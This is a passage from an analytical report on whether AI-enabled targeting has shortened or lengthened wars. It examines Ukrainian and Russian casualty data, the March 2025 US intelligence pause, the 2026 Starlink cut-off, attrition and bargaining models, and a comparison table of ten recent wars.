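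By this measure, Russia lost almost three times as many soldiers for the same amount of ground in late 2026 as in 2024 and early 2025. Either Ukraine's defence had become more effective, or Russia was attacking better-defended places, and the fortress belt is one of the most heavily fortified parts of the front. Losses for the same amount of ground did not rise from October to November, though total losses rose by a quarter. This fits with Russia attacking more while the defence stayed about as deadly, but two months are too few to be sure. More than a third of the ground Russia gained in November was also in areas its soldiers had already infiltrated.

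The net figure of over 3,400 is dramatic but nearly meaningless, because there would have been no gain to divide by if Ukraine had retaken another 20 square kilometres. From March to November as a whole, Russia lost about 300 square kilometres net, so losses per square kilometre gained can't be calculated.

### Did autonomy turn the war?

Defense One's *How Ukraine won the first great robot war* credits the change in 2026 to Ukraine's combination of air and ground drones, autonomy and swarming. A good deal of evidence fits this explanation. Hornet drones entered combat with the Azov corps early in the year, and in April and May Russia lost more ground than it took for the first time since August 2024. CSIS estimates that the ratio of Russian to Ukrainian casualties rose from between 2:1 and 3:1 to nearly 8:1 in the first half of 2026. It attributes the rise largely to the use of drones, including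 AI-enabled ones, in the campaign against Russian supply lines.

When Russia attacked harder in the autumn, it lost more than 122,000 soldiers in two months and gained almost no ground. Saillofest finds that between January 2025 and November 2026, Russia tended to gain less ground in months when its losses were higher. If the extra losses had come only from extra attacks, those attacks should have taken at least some extra ground. A supporter of this view can also argue that drones with AI matter despite their small share, because a few hundred Hornets that cut off a sector's supplies might have more effect than 100,000 FPVs at the front.

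The 8:1 ratio of Russian to Ukrainian casualties is weaker evidence than it looks. In January, CSIS estimated total casualties at 1.2 million for Russia and 500,000 to 600,000 for Ukraine, according to DW. By June, the Russian total had risen by 200,000 and both ends of the Ukrainian range by 25,000, which gives the 8:1 ratio. Russia's increase over those six months works out to about 33,000 casualties a month, slightly fewer than in 2025. The ratio rose because Ukraine's estimated monthly casualties fell by about two thirds.

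Even that fall is uncertain, because CSIS's ranges are too coarse to subtract one from another. The low end of its estimate of Ukrainian deaths rose from 100,000 to 125,000, the same increase as in the low end for all Ukrainian casualties. Taken literally, those figures would mean that every new Ukrainian casualty died. If Ukraine had 40,000 casualties in those six months instead of 25,000, the ratio was 5:1.

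If Ukrainian casualties did fall, robots could still account for much of the drop. A ground drone that carries ammunition forward keeps a driver out of danger, but a remote-controlled one with no AI does the same. Weaker Russian pressure would also have reduced Ukrainian casualties, and Russian units had lost much of their access to Starlink, the satellite internet service, in early 2026, just as the Hornets arrived.

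Higher losses alongside smaller gains show that Ukraine's defence was holding, but not which part of it had improved. Trenches, mines, artillery, piloted drones and better coordination could all produce the same pattern. The evidence that AI contributed is strongest for the damage to supply lines from spring 2026 onwards. The record losses of October and November are better explained by commanders who kept sending soldiers into a zone where drones, most of them probably still flown by people, were already killing them at a high rate.

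## What happened when armies lost intelligence or communications?

Monthly casualty totals can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed in Ukraine. A sudden loss of intelligence or communications is easier to study. If an army loses its satellite pictures on a Monday, it still has nearly the same soldiers, guns and trenches on Tuesday, so a sharp change in the fighting that week may come from the loss. Researchers call this a natural experiment because one input changes without their intervention.

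The war in Ukraine has had two interruptions in intelligence or communications. The United States stopped sharing much of its intelligence with Ukraine for about eight days in March 2025, and in February 2026 SpaceX cut off the Starlink satellite internet that Russian troops were using without permission. Each time, the side that lost access also lost ground within two weeks. But so much else changed at the same time that neither interruption gives a usable estimate of how much the intelligence or Starlink access had helped.

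A natural experiment is most convincing when one group loses something and a similar group keeps it. Suppose units that rely on satellite internet fly 100 drones a day before a cut-off and 60 afterwards, while units with other links go from 100 to 90. Bad weather and other causes that affect both groups would explain a drop of 10, and the cut-off would explain the other 30. The comparison would be misleading if the units that lost access were already in more trouble than the rest, or if the enemy sent extra troops against them.

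### Delta and the American cell in Germany

Ukraine's main system for combining intelligence is Delta, which volunteers began building after 2014 and which the whole army had adopted by summer 2025. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026) describes its use in an underground command post. In drone video, software put a red frame around a Russian soldier running along a tree line. A duty officer logged his coordinates, a marker appeared on a map that every unit nearby could see, and three attack drones were in the air within minutes. The first missed, so the officer sent the location and a video of the attack to two other units.

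A battalion chief of staff told Méheut and Konovalova that artillery once needed at least 20 minutes to open fire after a unit reported an enemy position, and now needs three to five. The speedup probably came from replacing a chain of radio calls with a shared map. AI detection can't explain it, because detection happens before the unit reports the position.

More hits recorded in Delta do not necessarily mean more casualties. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026) that confirmed drone hits rose from 105,798 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June. Yet Russia's estimated casualties in those six months were no higher than the 2025 average. The count of hits includes vehicles, shelters and enemy drones shot down, and units earn rewards for the hits they record.

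Ukraine also received targets from a US cell at an army base in Wiesbaden, Germany. A New York Times summary, *Key Takeaways From America’s Secret Military Partnership With Ukraine* (2025), reports that officers from both countries set priorities each morning. Analysts then searched satellite images, radio emissions and intercepted messages for Russian positions, and the cell gave Ukraine the coordinates. Officers called the positions "points of interest" because they thought "targets" sounded too provocative.

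The cell used Maven, the US targeting system. Its algorithms were suited to deserts and couldn't recognise tanks in snow until the Americans retrained them on new satellite images, Katrina Manson says in an interview with The Verge, *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026). On its busiest day in 2022 the cell passed on 267 points of interest. *Eric Schmidt is helping build Ukraine’s war machine* (2024), an extract from a book by David Sanger in the Australian Financial Review, says that Ukraine got a reduced version of Maven that did not depend on the most sensitive American intelligence, and that the Americans did not give precise targeting data. The later New York Times investigation contradicts this last claim, reporting that in the first year the cell vetted and oversaw virtually every strike by HIMARS, the American rocket launchers.

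### The intelligence pause of March 2025

President Trump and President Zelensky quarrelled in the Oval Office on 28 February 2025. *The Separation* (Entous, 2025) reports that Trump ordered a freeze on aid to Ukraine on 3 March and ordered it resumed on 11 March. A Ukrainian officer in Kursk, the Russian border region that Ukraine had partly occupied since August 2024, said that 3 March was the last day he received American coordinates for a long-range drone strike, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Daily Herald, *US pauses sharing intelligence Ukraine uses for strikes on Russia*.

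The interruption had begun earlier for some units. Another officer told the Post that at least one HIMARS group had gone about a month without coordinates for targets more than 65 kilometres behind the front. Comparing that group's strikes in February and March would therefore understate what it had lost.

Accounts of how much the United States withheld also differ. One person told the Post that the United States had stopped sharing everything except information to protect troops under attack. A source told Defense One that the pause covered only intelligence collected over Russian territory (*Even a brief pause in the flow of US arms and intel*, 2025). Kursk is in Russia, so the troops there lost intelligence by either account.

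The table shows how fast Russia retook ground in Kursk. It uses Institute for the Study of War (ISW) estimates from the Washington Examiner's *Did the US intel and military support pause lead to Russia’s Kursk*. The last row uses the New York Times report *Ukraine Retreats From All but a Sliver of Land* (2025).

| Period | Ground Russia retook | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 24 August 2024 to 28 February 2025 | about 650 km² | 3.4 km² |
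| 28 February to 11 March 2025 | about 285 km² | 26 km² |
| 12 to 16 March 2025 | most of the remaining 400 km² | over 60 km², if a tenth of the original area was left |

Russia advanced seven to eight times as fast in the period that includes the pause as in the previous six months, but it seems to have advanced even faster after the United States resumed sharing intelligence. Delayed mapping may explain part of this, since analysts often wait for footage before they mark a village as captured. Ukrainian troops were also already retreating, and new satellite pictures could not by themselves regain the positions they had left. Ground lost per day is therefore a poor measure of how much the intelligence helped Ukraine.

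The Ukrainian position in Kursk had been failing for months. Russian and North Korean troops had been attacking its flanks since December, and by mid-February they were within eight kilometres of the main supply route. Russia flew large numbers of unjammable fibre-optic drones over that road from early January, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *What happened in Russia's Kursk Oblast during the last month of defence* (2025). The Centre for Eastern Studies (2025), a Polish research institute, says Russia had broken the lines north-west of the town of Sudzha and brought the only supply route under fire before Washington's decision. It calls the effect of the pause an open question.

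On about 8 March, Russian soldiers walked through a gas pipeline and attacked Ukrainian units from behind, as PBS News' *Russian forces strike Ukrainian troops from the rear in Kursk* (2025) reports. Meduza's *Pushback in Kursk* (2025) describes the attack's influence on the offensive as unclear, while the Conflict Intelligence Team's *Dispatch March 7-10, 2025* (2025) concludes that it had no significant impact.

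Strikes would be a better measure than territory, but the public evidence covers only two days. According to Euromaidan Press' *ISW*, ISW saw no reports of Ukrainian strikes in Kursk on 7 or 8 March with HIMARS rockets or ATACMS, a longer-range American missile. This fits a loss of coordinates, but nobody has published how often such strikes took place there in February. The lack of ATACMS strikes may also have had a different cause, since Entous reports that even before the freeze, the American commander in Europe had refused to release Ukraine's last 18 for use in Kursk because he doubted they would get through Russian air defences.

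The figures for losses are weaker still. Euromaidan Press' *US intelligence suspension costs Ukraine hundreds of lives and critical position* (2025) repeats a claim in Time magazine that the pause had killed hundreds of Ukrainians by 8 March. CSIS's lowest estimate of Ukrainian deaths averages about 70 a day for the whole front, or 350 in five days. Even 200 extra deaths would have raised that toll by more than half. That could have happened during a collapse, but no public daily count exists to check it against, and a count would not show how many of the deaths American intelligence would have prevented.

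Meduza's *‘Especially problematic’* (2025) reports that soldiers in Kursk called the lack of American intelligence "especially problematic". George Barros of ISW told the Washington Examiner he was "pretty confident" that the pause in intelligence sharing sped up Ukraine's decision to withdraw, but said Russia might have pushed the Ukrainians out anyway. An analysis in The Insider finds that the position was untenable by early March and that the pause did not trigger the withdrawal, though it affected precision rocket strikes.

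The rest of the front offers a rough comparison with Kursk. British officials quoted by The Washington Times (2025) saw fewer Russian offensives outside Kursk than in the previous months. If the United States cut intelligence along the whole front, losing it was not enough to make a defence collapse within a week. If it cut only intelligence about Russian territory, the difference between Kursk and the rest of the front is consistent with the pause having an effect, but supplies were also already failing in Kursk.

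Russia also knew about the pause, because the director of the CIA confirmed it on television on 5 March. The Institute for the Study of War reported that Russian attacks in Kursk intensified on 7 and 8 March, and thought Russia might be trying to exploit the pause. If so, a secret pause of the same length might have harmed Ukraine less.

Ukraine could replace some of what it lost. It kept Delta, its own drones and access to European satellite images. Meduza's *U.S. pause on intelligence sharing with Ukraine* (2025) also mentions at least three secret bases, set up with CIA help, where Ukrainians intercept Russian communications. Two Ukrainian officers told *Time* that Europe was unlikely to fill the whole gap soon.

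The pause probably reduced precision strikes and brought the retreat forward, perhaps by days. Russia would most likely have retaken the area anyway, because the supply road was already under fire.

### The Starlink cut-off of February 2026

Starlink does not work inside Russia, but it worked for Russian troops in Ukraine, who got terminals from smugglers. Euromaidan Press' *Almost all Russian coordination relied on illicit Starlink* (2026) describes it as the main means of communication for Russian front-line units, which also used it for strikes deep behind Ukrainian lines.

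At Ukraine's request, SpaceX switched off every Starlink terminal in the country that was not on a "white list" approved by the defence ministry. The Star's *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces* (2026), a reprinted BBC report, dates the shutdown to 1 February. The Centre for Eastern Studies (2026) dates it to 5 February, and adds that by 9 February a ministry adviser was reporting mass deliveries of replacement Russian terminals. Some Russian units may therefore have gone as few as four days without Starlink or a substitute, though others must have waited longer.

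Soldiers on both sides noticed at once. "When Starlink shut off, silence fell," a Ukrainian electronic-warfare specialist recalled in *Starlink Shutdown Blunts Russia's Newest Battlefield Advantage* (2026). *What happened after Elon Musk took the Russian army offline* quotes a Russian soldier's message complaining that "basically no one has internet at all". In *'Don't believe in fairy tales'* (Post, 2026), a Ukrainian deputy battalion commander said that Russian pilots now had to pass on information by radio, which he could intercept. The cut-off therefore gave Ukraine a new source of intelligence as well as slowing the Russians down.

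Russian attacks reportedly fell after Starlink terminals were blocked, but the figures are vague. A source in Ukraine's General Staff reported fewer attacks in some areas, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). One man told the BBC, "I think they lost 50% of their capacity for offence" (*Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces*). He said the numbers showed this, but no daily counts of assaults or drone flights have been published to confirm it. There is also no separate estimate of either army's losses for those days.

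The change in territory is clearer. Ukraine regained 201 square kilometres between 11 and 15 February, about 80 kilometres east of Zaporizhzhia. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine makes fastest battlefield gain*, which cites an analysis of ISW data, calls this the largest gain in so short a time since June 2023, and nearly as much as Russia had taken in all of December. Russia had been advancing in that area since the previous summer, so the gain reversed the trend. That is better evidence of an effect than the faster retreat in Kursk, where Ukraine was already losing ground.

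But Ukraine had also sent more troops to join the counterattack, by some accounts two brigades (Wilk and Żochowski 2026, *Ukrainian counterattacks in Zaporizhzhia Oblast*). Ukraine asked for the cut-off and chose when to attack, so the two events were not independent. The fastest gains also came after replacement terminals had begun to arrive. Perhaps the replacements were too few or too slow, or the additional troops accounted for most of the gains.

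Some of the ground may not have changed hands. When Ukraine first attacked on 8 and 9 February, sources including the mapping project DeepState said that Russia had never captured the places in question, which lay in a grey zone that neither army fully held (Wilk and Żochowski, 2026, *Russians cut off from the Starlink system*).

The Insider's *No connection* attributes significant disruption to the restriction, but any effect after mid-February is hard to separate from that of the Hornet drones, which arrived at about the same time.

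### From lost data to the value of AI

Neither interruption removed AI alone. In March 2025 Ukraine stopped receiving coordinates found by both algorithms and people, while the AI in Delta kept working. If, for example, the pause cut precision strikes from 20 a day to 12, the eight lost strikes would reflect the combined contribution of American satellites, intercepts, analysts and software. The software might account for all, some or none of them. If European intelligence had also prevented the loss of another four strikes a day, the American contribution would have been 12 a day.

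The Starlink cut-off is even weaker evidence about AI, because losing communications affects different kinds of AI in opposite ways. Delta's detection software is of little use to a headquarters that receives no video from the front. Terminal guidance, by contrast, is most useful when a drone loses its link to the pilot. An army with many AI-guided drones might therefore suffer less from a cut-off than one that depends on pilots.

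With military records, researchers could properly estimate the effect of each disruption. For the March pause, they would need the American log of coordinates by day and sector, and Ukraine's record of each rocket or drone launched, including who had found the target and whether the weapon hit. For the Starlink cut-off, they would need to know how many terminals each Russian unit lost, and how many assaults and drone flights it carried out in the weeks before and after. They could then compare the units that lost the most terminals with the rest.

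Testing the effect of AI itself would require stopping the software while the data kept flowing. If staff at the Wiesbaden cell sometimes switched an algorithm off, as operators did in the Maven exercises, the logs could show how many fewer points of interest the cell found in those hours and how much longer each one took.

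## How could better targeting shorten or prolong a war?

Better targeting could shorten a war by destroying an army faster or by convincing a government to settle sooner. It could also prolong a war by making victory look achievable to a government that would otherwise have compromised. Theorists have studied these effects with models of attrition, in which armies fight until one has no soldiers left, and models of bargaining, in which governments fight until they agree on terms. None of these models was built for AI, so any conclusions drawn from them about AI-enabled targeting are inferences.

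### Lanchester's equations

The English engineer Frederick Lanchester published the best-known equations for attrition in 1916. Suppose Red has A soldiers and Blue has B. Each Red soldier puts α Blue soldiers out of action per day, and each Blue soldier puts β Red soldiers out of action. Then:

```
dA/dt = −βB
dB/dt = −αA
```

In the first line, Red's daily losses equal the number of Blue soldiers times their effectiveness. The quantity αA² − βB² therefore stays constant during the fight, so Red wins if αA² starts out larger than βB². This is called the square law, because an army outnumbered two to one needs soldiers four times as effective to fight to a draw.

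The table shows a fight to the last soldier between 10,000 Red and 8,000 Blue soldiers.

| Enemies put out of action per soldier per day | Days | Winner | Winner's survivors | Total losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.01 | 110 | Red | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Both 0.02 | 55 | Red | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Red 0.02, Blue 0.01 | 45 | Red | 8,246 | 9,754 |
| Red 0.01, Blue 0.02 | 99 | Blue | 3,742 | 14,258 |

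If both sides double their effectiveness, the fight ends in half the time with the same total losses. If only the stronger side improves, the fight is shorter and total losses are lower. If only the weaker side improves, it wins, but the fight lasts almost as long as before and total losses are higher.

These armies receive no replacements. Suppose instead that each has 10,000 soldiers with an effectiveness of 0.01 and gets 100 recruits a day. Each also loses 100 soldiers a day, so the fight can go on as long as recruits keep coming. If both sides double their effectiveness, losses rise to 200 a day. Both armies then shrink, which leaves fewer soldiers to shoot, until they level off at about 5,000 each and losses are back to 100 a day. The better weapons have caused 5,000 extra casualties in each army, but they haven't ended the war or permanently raised the rate of losses, which now depends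 on recruitment.

A small difference in starting numbers upsets this balance. If Red starts with 10,100 soldiers and Blue with 9,900, Red's lead keeps growing and Blue runs out of soldiers after about 460 days. If both sides are twice as effective, that takes about 197 days. A real government that saw it was falling behind would probably recruit more soldiers or spread them out.

Spreading out matters because the square law assumes that soldiers can see and aim at their enemies. When they fire blindly into an area, their hits also depend on how many enemies are in it, so Lanchester used a different equation for this case, the linear law. Drones and recognition software can turn blind fire into aimed fire, though soldiers can partly undo this by hiding and spreading out.

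Evidence against the idea that better targeting ends wars by attrition would be a long rise in an army's losses with no fall in its troop numbers at the front. Russia's losses in Ukraine stayed roughly level for much of the time that AI guidance was spreading. Limits on Russian recruitment could explain this, but it could also be that Ukraine had gained little from AI.

Nearly all wars end because the states agree to stop while they are still able to fight, according to *Bargaining and War* (Wagner, 2000). *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007) reports a smaller share, with 67 of 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991 ending short of total victory. In most wars, then, attrition matters mainly because it affects when governments settle.

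### War as a failure to agree

Since the mid-1990s, many political scientists have come to see war as a failure of bargaining rather than a pursuit of victory (Lake and Wan 2025, *Paradigm Shift*). The central argument, from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), is that war destroys lives and resources, so there should always be a deal that both sides prefer to fighting.

Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 points. State A has a 60% chance of winning a war for all of it, and the war would do 10 points of damage to each side. On average, A can expect 50 points from fighting and B can expect 30. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 points is therefore better for both than war.

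Fearon gives two main reasons why rational governments might still miss such a deal. The first is that each government has private information about its own strength and a reason to exaggerate. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a good plan, but the Russians would not have believed a boast, and explaining the plan would have helped them defeat it. An army with new targeting software has the same difficulty, because showing the enemy what the software can do gives him a head start on countermeasures.

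The second reason is a commitment problem. Even if both sides know exactly how strong each side is, they may fail to agree because one of them will have a reason to break the deal later and nobody can force it to comply.

Some scholars add a third reason, that certain prizes, such as a holy site, can't be divided. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, replies that the two states could draw lots for the prize, with the same odds of winning as in a war but none of the destruction. They don't because the loser might not accept the result, which is again a commitment problem.

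Fearon's argument does not cover leaders who misjudge their chances for emotional reasons or leaders who gain from a war while others bear the losses, though he considers both important in practice.

### Faster learning

If governments fight because they disagree about their relative strength, battles can help end the war by showing who is right. Suppose a government thinks its enemy is equally likely to be weak or strong, and expects to win 70% of battles against a weak enemy and 30% against a strong one. Once it has won four more battles than it has lost, it can be 97% sure that the enemy is weak. Against a weak enemy, building that lead takes ten battles on average, which is ten weeks at one battle a week or ten days at one a day. Better targeting that speeds up the fighting could therefore bring agreement sooner.

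Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, builds a model in which governments learn from both battles and talks. The war can end once they agree on how likely each outcome is, even if neither expects certain defeat. The more uncertain they are at the start, the longer the war tends to last. Slantchev (2006) corrects a mistake in the proof of the main result, so the model's details should be treated with caution. In the corrected analysis, a patient state of middling strength may make unacceptable offers just as a strong one would, so its opponent can't tell from the offers which it is facing.

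AI could also make battles a less reliable guide to how the rest of a war will go. In Ukraine, a technical advantage may last only a few months. If one side won this month because of software that the enemy will soon learn to jam, those victories are weak evidence of who will win next year's battles. A government that is losing can then reasonably hope that its next software update will turn the war around.

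Knowing more about an enemy may not be enough to prevent or end a war, either. Powell points out that Britain became surer of Hitler's aims during 1939 and went to war because of what it had learned. Slantchev's *The Power to Hurt* (2003) shows that destructive fighting is possible in theory even when both sides are fully informed.

If two governments clearly shared the same view of their military chances and still fought for years, that would count heavily against the learning theory. A lack of peace offers alone would not be good evidence against it. Fearon and Jin (2021), in *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, show that when a state has hidden military strengths or weaknesses, governments may fight for years without a serious offer, because a concession would reveal weakness and invite harsher terms. They learn during this time, then suddenly start to negotiate. When a state hides only how much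 the war costs it, and governments can make offers quickly, the model predicts almost no fighting.

### How a better chance of victory can prolong a war

*Fighting rather than Bargaining* (Fearon 2007) models a government that fights rebels without knowing whether they are weak enough to destroy. If the rebels accepted a modest offer, they would reveal their weakness, and the government would then offer them less. Weak rebels therefore refuse, and the government can learn how strong the rebels are only by fighting. The longer the rebels survive, the more likely they are to be strong. Eventually the government makes an offer that even strong rebels would accept.

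The next table applies Fearon's formula to an invented case. The government initially sees a 50% chance that the rebels are weak. It discounts the future by 5% a year, and the two sides' combined yearly cost of fighting equals the rebels' yearly wartime income.

| Average time needed to destroy a weak group | Expected length of the war |
|---|---|
| 10 years | none, the government settles at once |
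| 5 years | 4.4 years |
| 2 years | 3.1 years |
| 1 year | 1.9 years |
| 3 months | 0.7 years |

If a government would need ten years to win a war, victory isn't worth pursuing and it settles immediately. Better targeting that cuts this to five years makes victory worth pursuing, so the government fights for more than four years instead of settling. Further improvements then shorten the war. The same software could therefore prolong one war and shorten another, depending on how close the government already was to being able to win.

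The model depends on the government being free to withdraw its offers. Fearon thought in 2007 that binding offers would remove the delay, but Fearon and Jin later found that long wars are possible even when offers are binding.

Evidence against this mechanism would include governments offering more generous terms after they got better at targeting a hidden enemy. It would also include rebels accepting modest offers early, even though nothing stopped the government from going back on them.

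### Higher costs and fewer losses of one's own

If better targeting increases both sides' losses from fighting, it increases the number of deals that both prefer to war. In the earlier example, raising each side's losses from 10 points to 20 widens the range of acceptable shares for A from 50–70 to 40–80. Only future losses count, because settling doesn't change how many soldiers have already died.

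Targeting that spares a side's own soldiers makes that side less willing to settle. If drones cut A's cost of fighting from 10 points to 2, A will refuse any deal worth less than 58 points. Deals are still possible, but A has less reason to hurry. In Fearon's 2007 model, if the rebels take two years on average to destroy, halving the cost of fighting raises the war's expected length from 3.1 years to 3.9.

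Researchers could test whether lower losses prolong wars by looking at governments whose own losses fell sharply. If these governments became no more demanding and no more willing to continue, lower losses would not be prolonging their wars. If both sides came to expect heavier losses and neither changed its terms, it would look doubtful that rising losses push governments to settle.

### Killing leaders and negotiators

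Software that tracks individuals makes it easier to find and kill senior figures, which could prolong a war if the dead include negotiators. Slantchev argued in 2003 that talks can reveal more than battles do, because offers are deliberate while the results of battles depend partly on luck. His later correction weakens that argument, but replacing a negotiator still takes time, and the successor may lack the authority to make fighters obey a ceasefire.

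Killing leaders could also shorten a war. Fearon notes that leaders may order wars because soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. A leader who might be killed shares that risk and may be more willing to settle. If the leader who was killed had been blocking a deal, his successor might accept it.

The best evidence is therefore the course of the talks after the killing. The killing probably did little to prolong the war if the talks continued on schedule with the same terms, and little to shorten it if the successors made the same demands or harsher ones. A single case proves little, because the talks might have failed or succeeded anyway.

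### Fear of a rival's growing lead

Even if both sides learn from battle how strong they are today, that knowledge cannot make a promise about next year believable. Powell argues that this is why large, rapid shifts in power cause wars even between fully informed states.

Suppose a state with better drones has a 60% chance of winning a war now, but expects only a 30% chance next year, when its rival will have caught up. War would destroy 10% of the prize they are fighting over. The state can expect 54% of the prize if it fights now, but only 37% if it waits, because the rival will be strong enough next year to take the rest. The rival might promise to be generous, but it will have no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger. If the state cares enough about the future, it fights now. If war destroyed 25% of the prize instead, the state would wait, because fighting would yield 45% and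 waiting 47.5%.

A war that has already begun can last longer for the same reason. A government with a temporary lead in targeting may refuse a ceasefire because the enemy would use the pause to train crews and copy the software. Fearon points out that a rising state can sometimes calm its rival by giving up a source of its new strength, such as territory. This is difficult with software, because it is harder for inspectors to confirm that nobody has kept a copy of the code than to watch a factory being dismantled.

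But leads in software may be too short and too small to prolong wars in this way. When power shifts gradually, the declining side can make a series of small concessions instead of fighting. In Ukraine, each side has repeatedly found countermeasures to the other's drones, so neither can be sure that it will be weaker next year. If governments with a shrinking technical lead regularly accepted ceasefires without outside guarantees, that would show that fear of a rival's progress is not what keeps wars going.

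Fighting may also solve a commitment problem by exhausting both sides. In Leventoğlu and Slantchev's model, each battle uses up resources, so a surprise attack would gain less, and at certain points this makes peace possible. By then, both sides may be worse off than if one had given up the whole prize at the start. Better targeting could bring exhaustion sooner, but only if it destroys resources faster than allies or industry can replace them.

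### Do precision and drones favour the defender?

Whether a new weapon helps attackers or defenders also affects how stable a peace would be. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 points. The winner of a war would take them all, but each side would lose 10 points by fighting. If A would win 70% of the time by attacking first but only 45% of the time if B attacked first, A needs at least 60 points to accept peace and B needs at least 45. That adds up to 105, so no division can satisfy both. If defenders have the advantage, and A would win 55% of the time by attacking and 65% by defending, A needs 45 points and B needs 25, so many divisions would satisfy both.

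Fearon distinguishes this from two other meanings of "offensive advantage". A weapon may reduce what an attacker loses by fighting, which narrows the range of deals both sides would accept but doesn't make their promises less believable. Or it may make total victory and total defeat both more likely, which can discourage war because governments fear being destroyed.

Drones that stop every advance could make a ceasefire safer but still prolong the fighting before it. An army that can't break through can't win quickly, so its government may settle, or it may keep fighting in the hope that the enemy will run out of soldiers or money first.

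The political scientist Stephen Biddle doubts that new weapons explain the stalemate in Ukraine. His 2023 essay *Back in the Trenches* points out that the war has included both rapid advances and long deadlocks, as the world wars did. He attributes much of the difference to how armies use their forces, including whether defenders have deep positions and reserves and whether attackers combine infantry, tanks and artillery well.

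Antonio Calcara and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about drones in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), based on the wars in Syria, Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh. They describe a contest between hiding and finding, in which drones are vulnerable to air defence and jamming and need support from other forces. They argue that drones do not by themselves favour the attacker, remove the need for close combat or make weak armies equal to strong ones. But those wars came before armies used small FPV drones by the million. Air defences built to shoot down a few large drones may not cope with thousands of cheap ones, and guidance software or a fibre-optic cable lets drones operate despite jamming.

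If attackers regularly broke through prepared lines when both sides had plenty of drones, that would contradict the view that drones favour defence. Biddle's explanation would be weaker if well-planned combined-arms attacks kept failing wherever drones were common, while similar attacks succeeded where drones were rare. These comparisons are hard to make in Ukraine because the sectors with the most drones also tend to have the most soldiers and the strongest fortifications.

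### Cheaper prediction and the value of judgment

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argue in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that AI will probably not produce fast, decisive wars. Machine learning makes prediction easier, including predicting that a shape in a picture is a truck. This makes good data and judgment more valuable, because prediction depends on them. Goldfarb and Lindsay use "judgment" to mean deciding what matters and what the army is trying to achieve.

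Suppose software finds 1,000 trucks in a day and an army can strike 50 of them. Someone has to decide whether to attack the trucks nearest the front, those carrying fuel, or none because a ceasefire is close. A poor choice wastes the 50 strikes even if the software is accurate. The enemy will also try to corrupt the data, as Russian crews may have done by painting stripes on their trucks. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect military organisations to become more complicated and uncertainty to persist.

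Their argument fits the US Air Force's warning against working through a list of targets without regard to the objective. The argument would look weaker if armies with poor strategy and inexperienced commanders regularly won quick settlements after buying better software, or if armies could cut the staff who choose and check targets without getting worse results.

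## Have wars with AI targeting been shorter or deadlier than others?

Recent wars with AI-enabled targeting have not been consistently shorter or deadlier than wars without it. Since 2020, the wars with the most deaths per day have probably been those in Ukraine, where people flew most of the drones, and Tigray, where there are few reports of military AI. The 2026 war in Iran is the best test of whether striking targets quickly ends wars. The United States and Israel struck about 17,000 targets there in 38 days and killed the supreme leader, yet the two sides were still exchanging strikes in December.

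### Ten recent wars

The table counts wars that have not ended up to 7 December 2026, except for Sudan.

| War | Dates | Length | Deaths | Deaths per day | Reported AI use in targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagorno-Karabakh | 27 September to 10 November 2020 | 44 days | about 7,000 | about 160 | Little; mostly piloted drones |
| Tigray | November 2020 to November 2022 | 2 years | over 160,000 in 2022; up to 600,000 in all | about 445 in 2022 | Little |
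| Ukraine | from 24 February 2022 | over 4¾ years | 600,000–870,000 soldiers | 340–500 | Intelligence fusion, terminal guidance |
| Sudan | from 15 April 2023 | over 2½ years by the end of 2025 | about 62,000 in massacres in 2025 alone | about 170 in massacres in 2025 | Little |
| Gaza | 7 October 2023 to 10 October 2025 | 2 years, with two truces | 67,000 counted, perhaps over 100,000 | 90–140 | Lavender, the Gospel |
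| Lebanon 2024 | 23 September to 27 November | 65 days | about 4,000, including the year before | at most 62 | Israeli decision support, few details |
| India–Pakistan | 7 to 10 May 2025 | 4 days | under 100, by each country's count of its own dead | under 25 | Indian intelligence fusion |
| Iran 2025 | 13 to 24 June | 12 days | 1,100–1,200 | 90–100 | Israeli decision support |
| Iran 2026 | from 28 February | 38 days to the first ceasefire, 282 days so far | 3,500–7,700 in Iran by April | 90–200 before the ceasefire | Maven, Israeli decision support |
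| Lebanon 2026 | from March | about 9 months | about 4,400 | at least 15 | Israeli decision support, few details |

The usual source for such comparisons is the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), an Uppsala University project that records deaths in organised violence worldwide. *UCDP* (2026) gives at least 94,700 deaths in Ukraine for 2025, or 259 a day. This is a low minimum, since Russian inheritance records imply about 98,000 deaths that year on the Russian side alone. The table therefore adds the range of estimates from the Rosstat leak to CSIS's range for Ukrainian deaths.

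The figures for the two African wars are the least certain. *The Peace That Never Came*, heltaher's analysis of UCDP data on a personal website, gives the lower figure for Tigray by counting 162,453 deaths in Ethiopia in 2022. The African Union's envoy, Olusegun Obasanjo, estimated 600,000 deaths for the whole war. The Sudan figure covers only deliberate killings of civilians and excludes deaths in battle. It is the worldwide increase in such killings in 2025, which researchers attribute to Sudan.

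The death rates of the wars with little AI are spread across the upper half of the table. Azerbaijan and Armenia lost about 160 people a day in 2020, which is within the range for Iran in 2026. Death rates were highest in wars where large armies fought on the ground for years. They were lowest in Lebanon in 2026, a war of about nine months, and in the four days of fighting between India and Pakistan.

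Deaths per day are also a poor measure of how dangerous a war was for the people living through it. The daily death rates in Gaza and Iran overlap, but Gaza had 2.3 million residents and Iran has about 90 million. Even by the ministry's count, the war in Gaza killed about one in 34 people there. The war in Iran had killed roughly one in 12,000 by April, by the highest count.

### Are wars in general getting deadlier?

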